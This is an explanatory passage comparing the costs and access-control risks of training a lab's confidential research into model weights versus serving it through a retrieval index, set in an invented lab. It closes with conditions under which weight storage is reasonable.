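An index has a running cost because the model must read the retrieved text for every question. If each lookup adds 4,000 tokens, the lab's 6,000 daily lookups add 24 million tokens a day. At Inkling's price of $1.87 per million input tokens, that is about $45 a day, or $940 in a month of 21 working days. A training run costs as much as nearly seven months of these lookups. The shared model is therefore cheaper if the lab's material and permissions change less than about once every seven months and the model answers well enough without lookups.

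If clearance is uniform, so that all 300 researchers stay cleared for everything until they leave the company, the lab withdraws access by closing their accounts, which works equally well for every design. The shared model would then be weaker than the other designs only in the evidence it provides and in cases where the model itself loses clearance.

The four-hour delay assumes that the index picks up permission changes automatically, but some products don't do this when the change applies to a whole folder. If nobody notices for 60 days, Mara can make about 860 lookups, four times as many as during the average wait for a new shared model. If lookups run through a shared service account, removing her from the group wouldn't end her access. A lab that can't reliably maintain its index permissions is safer with adapters that it loads and unloads by hand.

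Retraining daily would cut the average wait for a new shared model from 15 days to 12 hours, plus the training time. This would cost about $189,000 a month with Inkling. The lab would still have a separate version for each combination of permissions.

### When weight storage is acceptable

There is one security argument for keeping secrets in weights. RAND considers research insights harder to protect than model weights because insights are spread over so many places. A lab that already guards its weights closely might therefore prefer a trained model to a search tool connected to every document store. However, training adds another copy of the secrets without removing the existing ones, so this helps only if the lab also cuts off other access to the documents.

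Training on research secrets is reasonable if the following conditions hold:

- Everyone who will use the model may read every training document, and the lab expects this to last for the model's working life or until the secrets lose their value.
- The documents enter in a final stage of fine-tuning or in a separate adapter, and the lab keeps the earlier model and a complete list of the training documents.
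- The lab can manage without knowing which document an answer came from.
- The weights, including backups and distilled models, stay on machines that only cleared staff control.
- The lab has decided in advance who can order the model's retirement, and can afford to lose it on the day that happens.

A company that fine-tunes models through an outside provider may fail the second condition, because the exact model it started from may no longer be available when it needs to retrain. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform, and Thinking Machines regularly withdraws older models from further training.

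In the invented lab, most of the 10,000 documents on general methods meet these conditions. The reports on project 7 stopped meeting them when the lab decided to close the project.
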